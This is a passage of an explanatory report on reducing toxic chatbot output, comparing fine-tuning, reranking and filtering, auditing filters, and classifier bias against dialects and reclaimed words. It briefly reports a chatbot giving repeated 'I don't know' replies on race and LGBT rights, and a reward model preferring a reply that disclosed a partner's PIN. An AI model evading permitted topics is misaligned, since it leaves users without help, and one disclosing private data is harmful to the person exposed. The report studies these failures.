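### What fine-tuning does better and worse

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the generator needs no extra computation for each reply and can stream its text as usual. Like steering, it can improve replies to hard messages. It also becomes cheaper than reranking at high volume. If fine-tuning cost £2,000 and reranking cost an extra 0.3p per message, the break-even point would be about 670,000 messages.

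It can also reduce toxicity more than steering does. *Detoxification for LLM* compared models fine-tuned on its rewritten text with DExperts on four generators. The table gives two of them, with toxicity probabilities for the kinds of hostility covered in training:

| Generator and method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Variety of word pairs | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
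| Llama-2-7B, unchanged | 59% | 7.5 | 0.41 | 40.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, DExperts | 45% | 10.6 | 0.40 | 37.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 16% | 18.4 | 0.21 | 38.6% |
| Falcon-7B, unchanged | 59% | 10.7 | 0.43 | 39.3% |
| Falcon-7B, DExperts | 29% | 28.2 | 0.39 | 36.8% |
| Falcon-7B, fine-tuned | 13% | 25.0 | 0.21 | 35.1% |

The fine-tuned models were much less toxic, but their text had about half the variety. This especially hurts reranking, because similar candidates offer little choice. Not every kind of fine-tuning necessarily reduces variety, and these are older models that developers had not trained as assistants.

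Fine-tuning also makes the standard harder to change. If the parcel company decides that "rotten" is acceptable, it can edit a guard model's policy the same afternoon, but a fine-tuned generator needs another round of training and testing. The company would also have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever it switched generators. A tool with a strict mode for schools and a loose one for novelists might need two versions of the model. A fine-tuned generator still needs a filter wherever a single obscenity would be unacceptable.

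### Matching the method to the product

Operators can combine filtering and reranking. A sensible design draws one reply and filters it. If the filter stops the reply, the software draws three more in parallel, discards those that fail and shows the highest-ranked of the rest. If none passes, it rewrites one or sends a fixed message. With a perfect scorer and the same traffic as before, this design takes 1.06 draws per message and refuses 0.66% of messages, and nobody waits for more than two rounds of generation. Where quality matters on every message, the operator can draw all four replies at the start, as LaMDA did with 16 replies.

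The number of draws should still depend on the scorer's errors and on how much harm one bad reply would do. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large Google language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for applications. A best-of-4 reranker without a filter could meet that limit on the traffic above, since it shows bad text 0.81% of the time even with the flawed scorer. At that rate, a company that handles a million messages a month would still send about 8,000 bad replies.

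| Consideration | Situation | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The operator can only send and receive text | A clear prompt, then a filter with one retry; reranking if quality varies |
| Access | The operator runs the model itself and gets many hard messages | Steering or fine-tuning, with a filter on the result |
| Latency | Text must appear at once | A prompt or fine-tuning, with a filter on each sentence |
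| Latency | Customers can wait for a whole reply | Retrying if any acceptable reply will do; reranking if the best one matters |
| Need for audit | Staff must be able to explain each decision | A filter or reranker that logs every candidate and score, preferably from a classifier that gives the same score each time |
| Cost of one bad output | Much higher than the cost of a refusal | A strict filter as the last step, and few retries |
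| Cost of one bad output | Low, while a dull reply defeats the purpose | Reranking with a loose cutoff |
| Diversity of users | One standard suits everyone | A single filter, or fine-tuning if volume is high |
| Diversity of users | Users want different things | Reranking or prompting based on preferences that users state, within a common cutoff |
| Several of these at once | Quality matters and a bad reply is costly | The combined design: filter first, rank what passes, and rewrite or refuse if nothing does |

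## Checking the result and finding who is wrongly blocked

After choosing a design, an operator has to label a sample of its own system's replies to measure how often the design fails on real messages. It also has to check whether the errors are spread evenly across groups, because a filter with a low average error rate can still block one group's language several times as often as everyone else's.

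### Auditing a filter

If the earlier filter checks a million replies in a month, it blocks 24,400 and shows 975,600. Staff tend to look at the blocked replies, because the log lists them and customers complain about refusals. Reviewing them shows how many blocks were mistakes, but not how many rude replies reached customers. An audit therefore also needs a random sample of the replies that were shown.

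The people who label the samples need to see the customer's messages, the reply and the company's policy. They shouldn't know what the filter decided, in case they defer to it, so staff should shuffle the two samples together. In their 2021 study, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text. The raters saw the prompt and judged whether the model's continuation added to the toxicity already there. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because reading abuse can be distressing, raters could decline the task or alternate it with other work.

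Suppose 408 of 500 blocked replies turn out to be acceptable, which is 81.6%. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

or 3.4 percentage points here. The filter therefore wrongly blocked between about 19,100 and 20,700 replies that month, which is 1.9% to 2.1% of the acceptable ones. For most purposes that is precise enough.

Wrongly passed replies are harder to count because they are rare. Suppose staff label 3,000 shown replies and find no bad ones. If the true share of bad replies is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^3000, which falls to 5% when r is 0.0998%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of shown replies are bad. When no bad replies are found, this limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of replies labeled. But 0.1% of the 975,600 replies shown each month is more than 900 bad replies.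 The filter in this example passes 500, and a sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about one time in five. Finding one bad reply in the sample would raise the limit to 0.16%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 labels with no bad replies.

Labelling mistakes matter more when bad replies are this rare. If labellers mark one good reply in 200 as bad, a sample of 3,000 will produce 15 false alarms, while the expected number of real bad replies is only 1.5. A second person should review every shown reply that anyone marks as bad.

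Welbl and colleagues used a more efficient sample, which included extra texts with high classifier scores, and weighted the results to correct for this. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of the parcel company's shown replies contains 450 of the 500 bad ones. If staff label 1,500 replies from that tenth and 1,500 from the rest, they should find about seven bad replies. Each labelled reply from the top tenth represents 65 replies in the full traffic, and each one from the rest represents 585. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 400 replies to 240. However, even if staff found no bad replies in the low-scoring sample, the low-scoring traffic could still contain up to about 1,750. This sample gives a better estimate than a simple random sample but a weaker guarantee about polite insults, which a classifier tends to score low.

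Splitting the results by topic, dialect and language leaves a smaller sample for each group. If the 3,000 clean replies were in ten languages, with 300 in each, the company could say only that the rate in each language is below 1%. Wrong-block rates are easier to compare between groups. Suppose replies about one topic make up 5% of acceptable traffic but 41 of the 408 wrong blocks, or 10%. The wrong-block rate for that topic is then about twice the average, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 2.6 times.

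### When the score stops being informative

In 2021 Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, showed what can happen when developers rely on an automatic score instead of an audit. They tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic and measured the result with Perspective API. One method removed training documents with high toxicity scores, and its strictest version kept only 22% of the training documents. Another method, an output filter, generated up to four continuations and used the first one that passed, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table shows the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25.

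| System | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 8% |

At 1%, the score had almost no room left to improve, so the researchers asked people to rate the texts. The average human rating had also improved, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were acceptable to the raters. As with the earlier filter, mistakes probably make up a larger share of what the classifier flags when toxic text is rare.

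Many of these mistakes involved particular groups. When the model with the strictest data filtering produced texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay". Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text in general, by about as much as shrinking it to a third of its size. The decline was greater for text about women and ethnic minorities, and for tweets in African American English. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, but afterwards it was worse at predicting the ones about actresses.

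The automatic score may also have misled anyone comparing dialects. After filtering, Perspective flagged at least one toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found average toxicity of 2% and 4%, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. They rated only 100 continuations in each group, so they could have missed a real difference, but the gap in the automatic scores may have come largely from the classifier.

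Researchers often look for this kind of damage by measuring loss, which is how badly a model predicts a given text. Welbl and colleagues prove that loss can miss the damage an output filter does. If the filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given text, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. For a 200-token text and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 0.012, compared with a loss of about 3.4 on the sentences about actors. A filter could therefore block nine in ten texts about actresses and hardly change the loss. Counting wrong blocks by topic would reveal the problem.

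Later research has confirmed the pattern. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers and describes repeated findings that Perspective flags too much African American English and too much text by or about LGBT people. Perspective also misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise, and it sometimes flags replies that argue against hate speech. Errors differ by language too. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

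The effect sizes in the 2021 study are a poor guide to current systems, because its generator was small and had not been trained as an assistant, and Perspective has changed since then. But an output filter applies a classifier's errors directly to each reply, however good the generator is.

### African American English in classifiers and reward models

The bias against African American English begins with the people who label the training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that features of the dialect were associated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data for *Racial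 Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* and found racial bias in all five. Sap and colleagues proposed telling annotators the likely dialect and race of the author before they rate a text.

A parcel company's chatbot rarely writes in any dialect, so this bias affects it mainly if the filter also checks customers' messages. The bias is more serious in a writing tool, where a user might ask for help with a message to a cousin and be refused because of its grammar.

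Rerankers can have the same bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used software to convert the texts into African American English, following grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. The models then picked the better reply four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. With the original text, a reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but after the conversion it gave the higher score to a reply that stated the PIN as 1234.

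All 17 models also gave lower scores to the converted replies than to the mainstream originals, typically by 0.65 standard deviations. If the differences between paired scores follow a normal distribution, the original would score higher in about three of every four pairs. The originals scored higher even when the user's message was in African American English.

For 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear preference. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are poorly suited to reward models. But speakers had rated the spelling changes in the converted texts only moderately natural, so some of the 17 models may have been penalising awkward text rather than the dialect. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem,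 because both replies in each comparison had been converted in the same way.

A reranker with this bias shows the mainstream candidate each time, so an audit of blocked text would not detect the bias. The operator has to store the losing candidates too and check whether replies in one dialect lose more often than their quality justifies. The operator also has to ask users what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

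### Reclaimed words

Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, giving the words a friendly or proud meaning. The best-known example is "queer", which now appears in the names of university courses. Classifiers often miss the change in meaning. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two classifiers on examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier from Dolma, a project that filters training text for language models, flagged 7.81% of the examples. HateBERT, a model for detecting abuse, flagged 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, but other slang could score just as high.

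*SLAyiNG* doesn't test whether these classifiers also miss hostile uses of the same words, which an operator would need to know before relaxing its filter. To test for both kinds of error, an auditor needs examples in which the word stays the same and the intent changes, or the intent stays the same and the word changes. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes one way to build them. The researchers blanked out the slur in each of a set of tweets by gender-queer authors, then filled the blank with each of eight words. Gender-queer annotators judged whether each result was harmful.

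A filter may be right to block a reclaimed slur in a chatbot's reply. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so it can't use such a word as a member of the group would. They therefore consider reclaimed terms unsafe in generated text, though they acknowledge that this approach would be wrong for some applications. Their argument is persuasive when a chatbot is speaking for itself, but much weaker when a user asks for the history of the word "queer" or wants help editing a speech for a Pride march. In those cases the words belong to the user or the subject, as the swearing in a novel belongs to a character.

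### Letting users relax the filter

An operator can let users decide some of these cases. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, replaced the single threshold with two, at 0.35 and 0.7. Their system showed replies that scored below 0.35 and blocked those at 0.7 or above. For replies in between, it told the user which phrase had caused the high score and asked whether they wanted to see the reply. Users who said yes could then choose whether to allow the phrase for the rest of the session, while those who said no would not see the phrase again.

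Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind tried the system, and the researchers analysed results from 27. Each volunteer had two conversations about identity, of up to ten minutes each, with a chatbot based on the Chinchilla language model. One conversation used a fixed threshold of 0.35 and the other used the adjustable filter. Volunteers chose to see the flagged reply every time. When prompted about future replies, they adjusted the filter 68.3% of the time, declined 14.5% of the time and postponed the decision otherwise. The adjustable filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 for the fixed threshold. Its average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 66.8 out of 100, compared with 58.9 for the fixed threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 13.8 points for the improvement.

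However, the volunteers felt less able to change the chatbot's responses with the adjustable filter than without it. The researchers suggest that offering some control raised expectations that the system failed to meet. The filter can only show or block a reply, so it can't improve a dismissive or repetitive one.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary products. The researchers chose low thresholds so that the filter would intervene often, which also made the fixed version more annoying. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers didn't ask about their backgrounds, so the study can't show whether the method helps people whose language tends to get blocked. The volunteers' comments still illustrate the problem the method is meant to solve. One volunteer got so many "I don't know" replies about race and LGBT rights that they talked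 mostly about social class instead.

The design scores phrases of two or three words, so a phrase that a user has allowed will pass later even in an insult. It also still blocks anything that scores 0.7 or more. Reclaimed slurs tend to get the highest scores, so the adjustable range may exclude many of the words that inspired the proposal. Raising the upper threshold would include them, but users would also get more offers to view real abuse.

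This approach suits a writing tool better than a help desk, where the company's reputation is at stake and few customers want to adjust a filter. Users' decisions could help an audit find phrases the filter wrongly blocks. They couldn't reveal offensive replies that score below 0.35, because users are never asked about those.

### The end of Perspective API

Much of the research on toxic output depends on Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free of charge since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and the company will not help users migrate directly to another tool. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

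An operator that uses Perspective as its output filter needs a replacement before then. It also needs to check what its software does when the service stops responding, since it might show every reply unchecked or refuse every request. The old threshold won't carry over to the replacement. While both services are running, the operator can score the same labelled replies with each and use the error rates to choose a new threshold.

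Researchers lose the ability to repeat old measurements, although these were less repeatable than many assumed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, from 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, even though the text was the same. Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime and had given users no way to keep the old version.

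These changes also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, about six months after its launch. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 moved to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. For UDDIA, a method of reducing toxicity published only months earlier, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% with no change in its outputs. A new method scored in 2023 could therefore appear to beat an older one just because Perspective had become more lenient.

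Hartmann and colleagues describe further problems with relying on a single tool. Researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, then to grade the models trained on the rest. If Perspective wrongly removed text about gay people, it would also give the resulting model a good grade for avoiding the subject. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by using a different classifier for their output filter, but they still used Perspective to choose the training data and grade the results.

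Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation didn't mention. A 200-token reply in English has around 800 characters, so an insult near the end would have had no effect on the score. Welbl and colleagues found that cutting every continuation off after 20 tokens sometimes left half a word, such as "ass", which could trigger the classifier. An audit should therefore use complete replies and check that the classifier scores each one in full.

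Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a record of them. Researchers can compare a new classifier with these scores but can't use them to score new text. The paper recommends that new work use human labels where possible, or classifiers that anyone can download and keep unchanged. It finds no existing tool with both a fixed version and a clearly defined scope. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use for it. The paper criticises Perspective at length partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and warns readers not to conclude that tools whose developers disclose less are better.

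An operator can guard against changes in the classifier with a method that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. It keeps a fixed set of perhaps a thousand human-labelled replies and rescores them regularly. If the scores change, the classifier has changed, and the operator needs to recheck its threshold and any comparisons with earlier months. Recording the date and version with every score lets the operator tell whether a rise in rudeness came from the generator or the classifier.

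### Swearing that stays in the reasoning

An audit also has to cover the right text. Many models write out reasoning that most users never see, and it can differ a lot from their replies, as Vals AI's study of swearing shows. *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) searched the reasoning and messages of 102 models in 200,353 runs, each an attempt by a model to complete a task, usually over many steps. It found no swearing from 88 of the models. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs, and usually wrote "wtf". All 14 models that swore came out on or after July 16, 2026.

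Almost all of the swearing was in the reasoning. Excluding one model that Vals covered in an earlier post, 33 graded runs contained the f-word, and none had it in a message. TechSpot reports that runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs.

Despite that difference, swearing isn't a good way to detect failure. The earlier post, Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), covers a model from Thinking Machines that used the f-word in 50 of 2,655 runs. Of the 48 that were graded, 46 failed (a precision of 96%), but about 75% of all the model's graded runs failed too. Only about 4% of the failures contained swearing (the recall). The model swore mainly in very long runs, and never in one of fewer than 100 steps, so the lower success rate of runs with swearing may partly reflect harder tasks.

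When Vals counted swear words, it had to exclude a programming language called Brainfuck and a gene called FucK. Its count also left out censored spellings, which Inkling 2 Small used 787 times in a single run. An operator's word list would need to include those spellings if the text could reach a customer.

A profanity filter on hidden reasoning would stop about one MiMo run in 12 for language that no customer would see, including some runs that would have succeeded. Reasoning needs screening only if the app displays it or a summary of it. Final replies always need checking, however clean they were in this study, because Vals tested models on tasks such as programming and legal work, not on conversations with angry customers, and TechRadar reported that ChatGPT used the f-word in a reply that the user saw.

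Vals also didn't examine what the models wrote through tools, the functions that let a model edit a file or send an email. A parcel company's agent might reply politely in the chat but leave the driver a rude note in the delivery instructions. The company should check that note before the tool sends it.
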